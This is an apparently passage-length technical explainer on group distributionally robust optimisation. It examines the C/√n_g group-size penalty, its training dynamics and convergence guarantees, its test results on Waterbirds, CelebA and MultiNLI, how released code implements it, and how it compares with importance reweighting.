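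Alloula and colleagues propose that the important factor is the distance between groups in the pretrained network's internal features. If two groups have similar features, examples of one can stand in for examples of the other. They prove a version of this for the case where only the final layer changes. Their experiments measure performance on new data rather than the generalisation gap, so they do not test the size penalty directly, but they give reason to doubt that a group's size alone predicts how well the model will generalise to it.

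### One constant for every group

Using a single C assumes that the gap shrinks with size in the same way in every group. Rolf and colleagues tested a related assumption by training models on many combinations of group size and total data size. They then described each group's loss on new data with the formula

a_g · n_g^(−p_g) + b_g · n^(−r_g) + f_g,

in which the three terms represent the group's own examples, all the examples together, and a floor that more data cannot remove. If the first term behaved like the size penalty, the exponent p_g would be 0.5 in every group.

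On a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the fitted exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, close to that value. On images of skin lesions, they were 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over and 0.13 for younger patients. On census data used to predict income, they were 0.21 for men and 0.02 for women. These differences would affect the penalties in practice. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by about 62 to 1, so the smaller group's penalty is 7.9 times the larger group's with an exponent of 0.5, but only 2.3 times with an exponent of 0.2.

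Rolf and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the individual estimates, because a range of parameters fits the data about equally well. The formula also describes the whole loss on new data, including errors that the model makes in training. Still, of the ten groups, only the two photograph groups have an exponent near 0.5, so the square-root rule looks like a reasonable default for some image data rather than a general law.

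### A fixed estimate of a changing gap

The size penalty applies at full strength from the first training step, when the network has learned nothing from the training examples and any gap is due to chance. As training continues, the gap depends on how closely the network fits the data. Under ERM, for example, the strong ℓ2 penalty almost closed the accuracy gap for blond men in CelebA, although the group's size had not changed.

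Theory also connects the gap to the training loss. Tosh and Hsu give a second form of their bound,

7√( D · L_g(θ) / n_g ) + 16D / n_g,

which applies whenever it is smaller than 9√(D/n_g). As the training loss approaches zero, the first part vanishes and the bound becomes proportional to 1/n_g instead of 1/√n_g. Vapnik's paper contains a similar result for classification errors. A penalty that followed these bounds would change during training, both in size and in how it compares one group with another.

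Tuning C partly deals with this problem, because the gap that matters most is the one at the end of training. But a value that suits one strength of regularisation may not suit another. Sagawa and colleagues tuned C at only one ℓ2 strength per data set, to avoid giving group DRO an advantage from extra tuning. They also left a full study of the penalty with early stopping to later work, because the groups' losses have not settled when training stops early.

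### Whether the penalties have the right proportions

Even if the upper bound is correct, 1/√n_g appears to understate how much the gap differs between waterbirds on land and landbirds on land. If the gap were proportional to 1/√n_g, it would be 7.9 times as large for the waterbirds. Before adding the penalty, Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy gaps of 15.4 points for the waterbirds and 1.0 point for the landbirds, a factor of about 15. This factor is imprecise, because an error of a few tenths of a point in the smaller gap would change it considerably. It also compares accuracies, while the penalty applies to losses.

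A steeper rule has some theoretical support. Cao and colleagues note that their bound may not be tight, and that some bounds of this kind might improve from 1/√n to 1/n for sufficiently large networks. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that a group's error falls roughly as 1/n_g when every group has a perfect predictor among the available models, compared with 1/√n_g in general. A 1/n_g rule would predict a factor of 62 on Waterbirds, so the measured factor lies between the predictions of the 1/√n_g and 1/n_g rules. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) examines when the faster rate holds for many groups at once, which theorists are still working out.

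The choice of exponent matters less than these factors suggest. With only two groups it would not matter, since tuning C can produce any difference between two penalties. With four groups, it affects the penalties for the middle two. If Waterbirds used a 1/n_g penalty, with the constant set so that the penalty for waterbirds on land still exceeded the largest group's by 0.233, the excess would fall from 0.114 to 0.068 for landbirds on water and from 0.028 to 0.009 for waterbirds on water. The order of the groups would stay the same. A more serious problem is that this order can be wrong when a small group has a small generalisation gap, and no choice of C or exponent can correct it.

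### Small but easy groups, large but noisy ones

A group of 56 examples might be easy to learn and look much the same in new data. With C = 2, its training loss plus penalty is 0.267 even when its training loss is zero. A group of 3,498 examples has a lower total as long as its training loss is below 0.233. The easy group is then the worst one under the adjusted objective, although the model cannot improve on it, and lowering the large group's loss any further does not improve the objective. If the easy group's real gap between training and test loss is close to zero, the penalty has made training focus on the wrong group.

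A large group with unpredictable labels causes a different problem. If no model can bring the loss on a group of 3,498 examples below 0.50, that group's loss plus penalty is at least 0.534. A group of 56 then has no effect on the objective until its training loss exceeds 0.267. The size penalty helps, since this threshold would be 0.50 under ordinary group DRO, but fully protecting the small group would require a larger C, which would make the problem with easy groups worse.

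Noise also affects how reliable a group's training loss is. In the simplest case, where the classifier is fixed and its true error rate is e, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n_g). This is 1.3 percentage points for an error rate of 1% on 56 examples and 0.8 points for an error rate of 50% on 3,498 examples. The smaller group's figure is only 1.6 times as uncertain, whereas the difference in group size alone would make it 7.9 times. Vapnik notes that the standard bound is close to the truth for error rates near one half but too pessimistic for low ones.

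*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of predictions about patients, gives three reasons why group DRO may do poorly in practice. Groups can differ in how fast the model overfits them, how much of the outcome is unpredictable, and the variance of the outcome. The size penalty addresses only the differences in overfitting speed, and only to the extent that they follow group size.

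Other corrections, such as the one Oren and colleagues used for news stories, account for how unpredictable each group's data is. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, describe an earlier proposal to replace each group's loss with its excess over the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that group. They themselves propose minimising the average of the k highest group losses, so that a single outlier cannot dominate the objective. An objective could contain both a baseline for noise and a penalty for size, since they correct for different problems, but this would require estimating more quantities from small groups.

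### The opposite use of group size in multi-group learning

Another branch of theory uses the same 1/√n_g to ask less of small groups. Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona formalised in 2021, seeks a single predictor f that does nearly as well on every group as the best available model for that group. In the version that Tosh and Hsu study, the requirement is

R_g(f) ≤ min_h R_g(h) + ε_g for every group g,

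where h ranges over the available models and ε_g is a tolerance that shrinks as the group grows. Large groups get a strict standard and small groups a loose one.

Their simplest algorithm, PREPEND, uses this tolerance to decide when to change its predictions for a group. It starts with the ERM model, then searches for a group and an alternative model whose training loss on that group is lower than the current predictor's by at least ε_g. When it finds such a pair, it adds a rule to the front of a list to use the alternative model for inputs in that group. It stops when no group offers a large enough improvement, which must happen eventually because every new rule lowers the overall training loss. With ε_g = 2/√n_g, the formula used in the table of penalties, the required improvement is about 0.034 for a group of 3,498 examples and 0.267 for a group of 56. An improvement of 0.10 would therefore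 be enough to change the predictions for the larger group but not the smaller one.

Both uses allow for the fact that a small group's training loss is an unreliable guide to its expected loss. PREPEND changes a group's predictions only when another model appears to be better for that group. An apparent improvement on 56 examples may be luck, so PREPEND requires stronger evidence for small groups and otherwise leaves their predictions unchanged. The adjusted objective is used to train one shared model, with more weight on the group likely to do worst on new data. Because the smallest group provides the least evidence about its expected loss, the objective adds the largest penalty to that group's training loss, which leads the model to fit its training examples more closely.

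Multi-group learning and group DRO also measure success differently. Multi-group learning compares the loss on each group with the lowest loss that any available model achieves on it, so an unpredictable group does not dominate, whereas group DRO compares the groups' losses with one another. PREPEND's rules depend on the group of each new input, which is unknown on Waterbirds and CelebA, so PREPEND cannot directly replace group DRO on those datasets.

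Later work keeps the looser standard for small groups. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) defines the goal using error bounds that shrink as n_g grows. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) uses a criterion that turns an overall bound of ε on excess loss into a bound of ε/γ for a group that makes up a share γ of the population. With ε = 0.01 and the group shares in the Waterbirds training set, this allows an excess loss of up to 0.86 for waterbirds on land and 0.014 for landbirds on land.

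Some variants of group DRO also give larger groups more weight. Zhang and colleagues multiply each group's expected loss by a scale factor instead of adding a term. In one of their methods, training draws on each group in proportion to its number of examples, which in effect gives smaller groups smaller factors. They aim to let large groups benefit from their extra data, instead of tying every group's guarantee to the size of the smallest. The study of patient predictions tried two additive terms, one that grows as a group's share of the data shrinks and one proportional to the square root of that share.

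## How the penalty changes training, and its first test results

The size penalty affects training only through the group weights q, which group DRO updates during training and which determine how far each group's examples move the model. It has no direct effect because it does not depend on the parameters θ, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero.

### The training algorithm

To find the worst group exactly, training would have to compute the loss on the whole training set before every step. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by writing the worst-group objective as

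min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

and adjusting both θ and q a little at a time. Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Choose one of the m groups at random, each with probability 1/m, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
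4. Change the parameters to θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and η_θ is the learning rate.

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25 and η_q is 0.1. If the algorithm draws an example with a loss of 2.0, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.2), or about 1.22. It then divides all four weights by their sum, which gives that group a weight of 0.289 and the other three 0.237 each. An example with a loss of 0.1 would have raised the weight by only 1% before the division. A group therefore gains weight over time if its losses are higher than those of the other groups.

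The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a smoothed version of training on the worst group. Every group still moves the parameters, but groups with higher weights move them further. Oren and colleagues' method for language models instead picked the topics with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that method unstable in some settings.

The algorithm chooses groups with equal probability, so group size does not affect the average step. On Waterbirds, training draws from the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land as often as from the 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land, so it draws each photograph in the smaller group about 62 times as often as each one in the larger group.

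Sagawa and colleagues train on batches of examples. The usual batch version computes each group's average loss in the batch, updates all the group weights at once and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training, but group DRO may need more epochs, which can increase the total compute further. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), ERM usually converged well before 300 epochs, and group DRO used more compute.

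### Where the penalty enters

With the size penalty, the second part of the step multiplies the group's weight by

exp(η_q · (ℓ + C/√n_g)).

The fourth part stays the same, because adding a constant to the loss does not change its gradient. The penalty therefore affects θ only by changing q_g.

At η_q = 0.1 and C = 2, the penalty alone multiplies the weight of a group of 56 examples by 1.027 at each update, and that of a group of 3,498 by 1.003. It therefore raises the ratio of the small group's weight to the large group's by about 2.4% per update. This compounds, so after 100 updates the ratio is 10.3 times what it would have been without the penalty.

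### What the convergence theorem covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best achievable worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Let ε_T be the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters, meaning the average of θ over all T steps, minus the lowest worst-group loss that any permitted θ achieves. Then the expected value of ε_T is at most

2m · √( 10 · (B_Θ² · B_∇² + B_ℓ² · ln m) / T ).

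Here B_Θ limits the length of the parameter vector, B_∇ limits how fast the loss can change with θ, and B_ℓ limits the loss itself. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 153,000 steps, each using one example. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The theorem also applies with the size penalty, because adding a constant to a group's loss doesn't change B_Θ or B_∇ and raises B_ℓ by at most the largest penalty. On Waterbirds with C = 2, B_ℓ would rise from 1 to 1.267, and the same guarantee would take about 206,000 steps.

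The theorem's main condition is that the loss is convex in θ, which means that along the straight line between any two parameter settings, the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Linear classifiers with the usual loss meet this condition, but neural networks such as ResNet50 and BERT do not. The theorem also applies to averaged parameters, whereas people normally use the parameters from a single point in training. If the algorithm draws its examples from a fixed training set, the guarantee applies to training loss and does not cover the generalisation gap.

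For convex losses, the original bound requires a number of examples proportional to m² · ln m / ε² to reach an error of ε. *Stochastic Approximation for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) reduces this to m · ln m / ε² by drawing one example from every group at each step. Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* that no method can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. The saving is a factor of about m, the number of groups, which is 4 in Waterbirds and 64 in the lipstick experiment.

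In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note that most guarantees for distributionally robust optimisation cover only convex problems. They prove a guarantee for a non-convex problem, learning a single artificial neuron with a squared loss, under conditions on how the inputs are distributed. Their algorithm finds a neuron whose error is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group error, plus ε.

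The evidence for whole networks is empirical. In *FAST-CAD* (2025), a study of stroke diagnosis, the worst-group loss during group DRO training was close to a linear function of 1/√t (R² = 0.96). Many slowly falling curves would fit such a function well, so this only weakly supports the theorem's rate outside the convex case.

### A worked example with C = 2

Suppose that during training a group of 3,498 examples has a loss of 0.30 and a group of 56 has a loss of 0.10. Ordinary group DRO moves weight towards the large group, which has the higher loss. With C = 2, the penalties are 0.034 and 0.267, so the adjusted losses are 0.334 for the large group and 0.367 for the small one. The small group now gains weight, although the model fits it better.

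The speed depends on the step size. If η_q is 0.1 and both losses stay fixed for 100 updates, the small group's weight relative to the large group's changes by a factor of

exp(0.1 · 100 · (0.3673 − 0.3338)) = 1.40.

Without the penalty, the factor is exp(0.1 · 100 · (0.10 − 0.30)), or 0.14. If these were the only two groups and they started with equal weights, the small group would have 58% of the weight after 100 updates with the penalty and 12% without it. This calculation assumes fixed losses, but in real training the changing weights would alter them.

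The relative weights stop changing when the adjusted losses are equal. For a small group s and a large group l, this happens when

L_l − L_s = C · (1/√n_s − 1/√n_l).

With C = 2 and these group sizes, the right-hand side is 0.233, so the small group keeps gaining weight until its training loss is that far below the large group's. If the large group's loss stayed at 0.30, the small group's would have to fall from 0.10 to 0.067. The step size does not appear in the formula, so it affects only how quickly training reaches the balance point.

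The table shows the same two groups at four values of C.

| C | Adjusted loss, 3,498 examples | Adjusted loss, 56 examples | Change in the small group's relative weight over 100 updates | Loss difference at the balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | × 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.234 | × 0.43 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.367 | × 1.40 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.635 | × 14.4 | 0.467 |

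At C = 1 the small group still loses weight, but more slowly than without a penalty. It gains weight only when C exceeds 1.71, the value at which the difference between the penalties equals the 0.20 difference between the losses.

The penalty sets a target for the difference between the groups' losses, and the algorithm finds the weights that achieve it. When the adjusted losses are equal, the small group's loss is 0.233 below the large group's, but its share of the weight could be 10% or 80%. A small group needs little weight if it is easy to fit and a lot if fitting it conflicts with fitting the larger groups.

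### When all the losses vanish

An overparameterised network with weak regularisation can bring every group's training loss close to zero. Without the penalty, the group weights then stop changing, because each update multiplies them by almost exactly 1. With the penalty, they keep changing because the adjusted losses are now just the penalties, which at C = 2 range from 0.034 for landbirds on land to 0.267 for waterbirds on land. The smallest group therefore has the largest adjusted loss at every update, however well the model fits it.

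If the weights start out equal and η_q is 0.1, waterbirds on land have 66% of the weight after 100 updates and 99.7% after 500. With 38 batches per epoch, 500 updates take about 13 epochs, out of 300 in the standard training on Waterbirds. Almost all the weight is then on this group's 56 photographs, which the network has already fitted. Their gradients are close to zero, so they barely change the network any further.

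The other groups now have very little influence on training. After those 500 updates, the weight of landbirds on land is less than 0.00001. If their loss then rose, their weight would not start to catch up with the smallest group's until the loss passed 0.233. At a loss of 0.333, their weight relative to the smallest group's would grow by 1% per update, and the two would be equal after about 1,170 updates, or 31 epochs.

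This is another reason to combine the penalty with strong regularisation, which keeps the losses above zero so that the weights can still affect them. Even so, long training is risky for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues found that its worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined, and that a generalisation gap remained at every strength of regularisation they tried.

### The first tests

Sagawa and colleagues tested the penalty on the two image data sets, using the same network and the same strong ℓ2 penalties as before. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

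| Accuracy measured | Without size penalty | With size penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 84.6 | 90.5 | +5.9 |
| Waterbirds, average | 96.6 | 93.7 | −2.9 |
| CelebA, worst group | 86.7 | 87.8 | +1.1 |
| CelebA, average | 93.5 | 93.4 | −0.1 |

On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate fell from 15.4% to 9.5%, a reduction of more than a third. If waterbirds on land were the worst group in both runs, the network classified 38 more of that group's 642 test photographs correctly. With that many photographs, each accuracy has a standard deviation of less than 1.5 points, so a gain of 5.9 points is unlikely to be due to which photographs were in the test set. Chance variation in training could still explain part of the gain, since the comparison gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs.

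The gain came with lower accuracy on the larger groups. The two largest make up 95% of the weighted average on Waterbirds, so their combined accuracy must have fallen by about three points to lower that average by 2.9. Among 1,000 new photographs with the same group proportions as the training set, the penalty would add about 29 errors overall. Only 12 of the 1,000 would show waterbirds on land, and an improvement of 5.9 points on that group would prevent fewer than one error. The penalty is worthwhile for someone who cares about the worst group or expects it to become more common, but not for someone who wants the fewest errors on data like the training set.

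Group DRO can cause the same kind of trade-off without a size penalty, because it raises the weight of the group with the highest loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used it to correct a model trained on an artificial data set called Squares. In one version of the data, the model had misclassified nearly all the minority examples. Group DRO corrected about half of them but reduced accuracy on the majority groups. In another version, accuracy on the majority groups stayed high.

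The CelebA result is much weaker. If the 180 blond men in the test set were the worst group, the rise of 1.1 points means that two more photographs were classified correctly, 158 instead of 156. Sampling error in a test group of that size alone has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Group DRO with early stopping and no size penalty had already reached 88.3%, slightly better than the strong ℓ2 penalty and the size penalty together.

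Sagawa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the more even gaps that the strong ℓ2 penalty leaves on CelebA. But the size penalty tested on CelebA was also weaker than the successful one on Waterbirds, because CelebA's groups are larger. Even at C = 5, blond men and non-blond women balance when their losses differ by only 0.116, half the difference that C = 2 produces on Waterbirds.

The penalty also reportedly helps with early stopping. Group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA when the penalty and the stopping epoch were tuned, along with the other settings, for worst-group validation accuracy. These figures combine the effects of several choices, so they do not show how much the penalty contributed.

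### Too small and too large a constant

Sagawa and colleagues plotted each group's training and validation accuracy on Waterbirds over time, with the penalty at C = 0, 2 and 4. At C = 0, waterbirds on land had a large gap between training and validation accuracy, which lowered the worst-group accuracy. At C = 2, the four groups had similar validation accuracies. At C = 4, the penalty overcompensated, raising validation accuracy for the smaller groups but lowering it for the larger ones, such as landbirds on land.

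The balance point explains why. Suppose the network fits waterbirds on land perfectly. At C = 2, landbirds on land then gain weight relative to that group only if their loss exceeds 0.233, which corresponds to a typical probability of 79% for the correct label. At C = 4, the threshold is 0.467, or a probability of 63%. At a C of about 6, it would be 0.693, the loss of a model that gives each of the two labels a probability of 50%. Training could then leave landbirds on land, the largest group, no better than guessing without making it the worst group under the adjusted objective. The range from 0 to 5 therefore covers nearly all the values that make sense for Waterbirds, but only the weakest ones for CelebA, where the threshold reaches 0.693 at a C of about 30.

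### How the constant was chosen

Sagawa and colleagues chose among six values of C by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, so they needed group labels for that data. The six values included zero, so tuning could reject the penalty. But the test compares the best of six training runs with a single run at C = 0, and the best of several runs tends to benefit from luck. This bias is a serious concern for a gain of 1.1 points, though a minor one for a gain of 5.9.

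The Waterbirds validation set made the choice unusually easy. Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds, as they did in the test set, so it has 133 waterbirds on land. That is more than twice as many as the training set has, although the validation set is only a quarter of the size. With the training set's proportions, it would have about 14.

At an accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation is 2.6 points for 133 photographs and 8 points for 14. With 14, choosing between values of C whose accuracies differ by five or six points would be largely a matter of chance. The researchers acknowledge that tuning on a skewed validation set might be more difficult and noisier, and write that they balanced theirs to compare training methods under stable settings. In a real data set, the rare group would be rare in the validation set too, so C would be hardest to tune for the small groups the size penalty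 is meant for.

The researchers did not test the size penalty on MultiNLI because a stronger ℓ2 penalty had not helped there. The first tests therefore used one network on two image data sets and showed a clear gain on only one of them.

### Later tests of the constant

Few published experiments vary C while keeping everything else fixed. The closest to a replication is *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), which studies a variant of group DRO for uncertain group labels. Each example belongs to every group with some probability, and a group's size is the sum of these probabilities. For example, a photograph with a 70% chance of showing a land background adds 0.7 to the size of one group and 0.3 to that of another. The objective then adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, as before.

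With ResNet50 and the same ℓ2 strengths as in the 2019 tests, raising C from 0 to 2 increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 5.1 points, close to the original 5.9. This agreement makes it less likely that the Waterbirds result was a fluke of training, although both experiments use the same photographs, network and balanced validation set. Ghosal and Li also found that tuning C helped on CelebA, and they warn that a high value may make the model underfit the majority groups.

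The best value of C varied with the data and with the quality of the group labels. Ghosal and Li tried the same six values on four data sets. They predicted the groups with a classifier trained on either the whole labelled validation set or just 5% of it, to save labelling.

| Data set | C with the full labelled validation set | C with 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 |
| CelebA | 1 | 3 |
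| MultiNLI | 1 | 1 |
| CivilComments | 0 | 0 |

In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The best value of C was 0, so the tuned model used no penalty. The MultiNLI experiments include a positive value of C but no comparison at C = 0, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

Errors in the predicted groups may partly explain why Waterbirds needed a larger C with fewer labels. The classifier trained on the full validation set assigned the wrong group to 31 of the 1,057 photographs of waterbirds on water, and the one trained on 5% of the set did so for 98. Both recognised most of the 56 waterbirds on land. If each photograph counts towards its most likely group, the group "waterbirds on land" appears to have 83 members with the first classifier and 152 with the second. At C = 2, its penalty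 would fall from 0.220 to 0.162. Raising C to 2.7 would offset this, so the errors explain only some of the increase to 4, and noise in the tuning may explain the rest. Misclassifying a small share of a large group can make a small group look much larger than it is, which weakens its penalty.

Researchers still use the penalty. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies group DRO to networks pretrained on tables of data, with a step size of 0.1 for the weights and C fixed at 5. That value of C is the highest that Sagawa and colleagues searched, and well above the one that worked best on Waterbirds. Because C is fixed at a single value, the results don't show whether the penalty improves performance.

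### The released code and other implementations

Many people know group DRO through software rather than the 2019 paper, and the software often leaves out the penalty. Sagawa and colleagues released their code with a sample command for each of the three data sets, and all three commands set the option for the size penalty, "generalization_adjustment", to 0. They also turn on group-balanced sampling, which gives each group an equal chance of being drawn, as the algorithm does. Without it, about 22% of the batches of 128 on Waterbirds would contain no waterbirds on land and so provide no estimate of that group's loss.

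The sample commands for the image data sets also use the same weak ℓ2 penalty and long training as the runs in which group DRO fitted all the training data. Someone who runs them unchanged and keeps the final network, instead of an earlier one, uses neither the regularisation nor the size penalty behind the paper's best results.

Other implementations have no option for the penalty. One benchmark for changes in graph data, such as molecules, has a file, *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO*, that closely follows the batch version of the algorithm. It multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of the step size times that group's loss, renormalises the weights, and runs only if sampling is uniform over groups. But it uses the group losses without a term for group size.

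The version in GOOD, another graph benchmark, also lacks the size penalty, and it differs further by resetting the group weights to equal values in every batch, so differences between them cannot build up over time. With the setting of 0.1 shown in its documentation, two groups with losses of 0.30 and 0.10 get weights of 0.505 and 0.495, which is almost the same as minimising the plain average of the group losses. Adding a size penalty with C = 2 for groups of 3,498 and 56 would raise the small group's weight only from 0.495 to 0.501.

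A published result for "group DRO" may therefore come from training with the penalty, from training without it, or from a method that barely changes the group weights. Results from the last two do not test the size penalty, so a poor one is not evidence against it.

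## Reweighting small groups

A simpler way to help small groups is to give their examples more weight and keep the weights fixed throughout training. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a constant, usually one over its group's share of the training data, or n / n_g. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land has a weight of 85.6 and each landbird on land a weight of 1.37. The average of the weighted losses is

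(1/n) · Σ_g n_g · (n / n_g) · L_g(θ) = Σ_g L_g(θ),

so every group counts equally, whatever its size. This is a case of importance weighting, a general technique for training on one population and predicting for another. The target here is a population in which all groups are equally common.

Group DRO changes the group weights during training, according to the losses. It also minimises the largest group loss, whereas reweighting minimises the average of the group losses. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.20 on all four Waterbirds groups, while model B has 0.05 on three and 0.50 on the fourth. Reweighting selects B, whose average is 0.16, and group DRO selects A.

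Reweighting uses the group sizes only to stop large groups from dominating the average. Unlike the size penalty, it does not account for a larger generalisation gap in small groups.

### Fixed weights that reproduce group DRO

If the loss is convex in θ, some set of fixed weights leads to the same model as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for continuous losses when the permitted parameters form a convex, closed and bounded set. Under these conditions, the order of minimising and maximising makes no difference:

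min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ) = max_q min_θ Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ).

Let θ* be the group DRO solution and q* the weights that solve the right-hand side. Then q* is a worst mixture for θ*, and no model has a lower loss than θ* on the mixture q*. Training with the weights fixed at q* can therefore return θ*, although other models may have the same loss on that mixture.

For example, take a model with one parameter and two groups, with losses L_1 = θ² and L_2 = 4(1 − θ)². The maximum of the two losses is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both equal 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same θ. Equal weights give θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16, so they favour the second group too much.

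The right weights make the slopes of the two weighted losses cancel at θ = 2/3, but calculating those slopes requires already knowing the group DRO solution. Inverse group frequencies are only a guess at the right weights. In general, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, finding the weights means solving the max-min problem on the right-hand side, which is no easier than group DRO itself.

The same relation holds when each group's loss includes an added constant, such as the size penalty. If the first group's penalty exceeds the second's by 0.20, the balance in the example moves to θ = 0.62, and the matching fixed weights become 0.71 and 0.29. A larger penalty on a group corresponds to a larger fixed weight.

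Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove a converse that does not require convexity. Any local minimum of a weighted loss is also a local minimum of group DRO with suitable constants. The proof subtracts from each group's loss its value at that minimum, so every adjusted loss is zero there. A nearby model with a lower maximum adjusted loss would have a lower loss on every group, and therefore a lower weighted loss, which is impossible at a local minimum.

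Fixing the weights therefore also fixes how far apart the group losses may end up, but nobody knows that difference in advance. In the example, equal weights correspond to a penalty that is 0.48 larger for the second group than for the first. Słowik and Bottou suggest that the constants may be easier to choose than the weights, because people can compare them with the lowest loss a model achieves when trained on one group alone.

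### Non-convex losses

Neural network losses are not convex, and for such losses there may be no weights that make the group DRO solution minimise the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two training examples and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution θ* has a worst loss of 0.6, but for any weights the weighted loss is lowest at θ_1 or θ_2, each of which fits one example and has a loss of 1.0 on the other. If θ_1 has no loss on the first example, its weighted loss under equal weights is 0.5, which is lower than 0.6, and more weight on the first example lowers it further.

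Słowik and Bottou argue that this matters little in practice. If the group losses are differentiable, θ* is still a stationary point of some weighted loss, where the slope is zero, but it may be a peak instead of a valley. Gradient descent with those weights would move away from a peak, but so would the usual group DRO algorithms, because they also take gradient steps on a weighted loss. Such peaks are also unlikely in large networks, whose loss is nearly flat in most directions during training. Słowik and Bottou conclude that, in practice, an efficient DRO algorithm does not differ substantially from training with well-chosen weights. If they are right, the main practical advantage of group DRO is that it searches for the weights during training.

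### Upweighting against group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO with what they call upweighting. They implemented inverse-frequency weights through group-balanced sampling, because an earlier study had found this more effective than similar methods. Averaged over many batches, the gradient under this sampling is proportional to the gradient of the reweighted loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The standard deviations for the worst group reflect the limited number of test examples.

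| Data set | Worst group: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Average: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the two image data sets, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM. If the errors in the two accuracies are independent, group DRO's lead over upweighting is about 2 standard deviations on Waterbirds, 1.5 on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI.

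The size penalty may explain group DRO's lead over upweighting on Waterbirds. In the other experiments, group DRO without the size penalty reached only 84.6% with a strong ℓ2 penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below upweighting's 88.0%. But those runs used fixed settings, while upweighting used the best of three ℓ2 strengths and the best stopping epoch, and group DRO with the size penalty used the best of eight combinations of ℓ2 strength and C. The comparison therefore only suggests that the size penalty made the difference.

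The penalty cannot explain all of group DRO's lead on the other data sets. On CelebA, group DRO reached 86.7% and 88.3% without the penalty, compared with 83.3% for upweighting. On MultiNLI, the researchers did not use the penalty, and they trained all three methods for three epochs.

Upweighting did worse than ERM on MultiNLI, both on average and on the worst group. Equal group weights raise the share of the total weight given to entailments with a negation from 0.7% to 16.7%, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this problem because it lowers a group's weight once the model fits that group better than the rest. But the upweighting result comes from MultiNLI, which Bell and colleagues found to be the least informative benchmark.

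Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) later found smaller differences in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. They fine-tuned the same kinds of network, then retrained only the final layer, using weighted losses instead of balanced sampling. Mean worst-group accuracy over five runs was 82.6% for reweighting and 84.3% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 85.7% and 85.3% on CelebA, and 72.1% and 75.7% on a smaller version of MultiNLI with two labels. Only the MultiNLI difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

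### Why the weights lose their effect

Like group DRO, reweighting needs a model that cannot fit all its training data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why using the case where a linear classifier can separate the two labels perfectly. They treat a weight of 3 as three copies of the same example. Adding copies does not move the max-margin classifier, because it depends only on where the examples are.

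The shape of the usual classification loss explains why training approaches this classifier. Let z be an example's margin, the score by which the model favours the correct label. When z is large, the loss is close to exp(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · exp(−z) = exp(−(z − ln w)).

Weighting an example by w has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln w. A waterbird on land has 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which corresponds to a difference of 4.1 in the margin. This matters a great deal when margins are around 5. But on separable data the parameters and margins keep growing, and a difference of 4.1 is negligible once margins reach 500.

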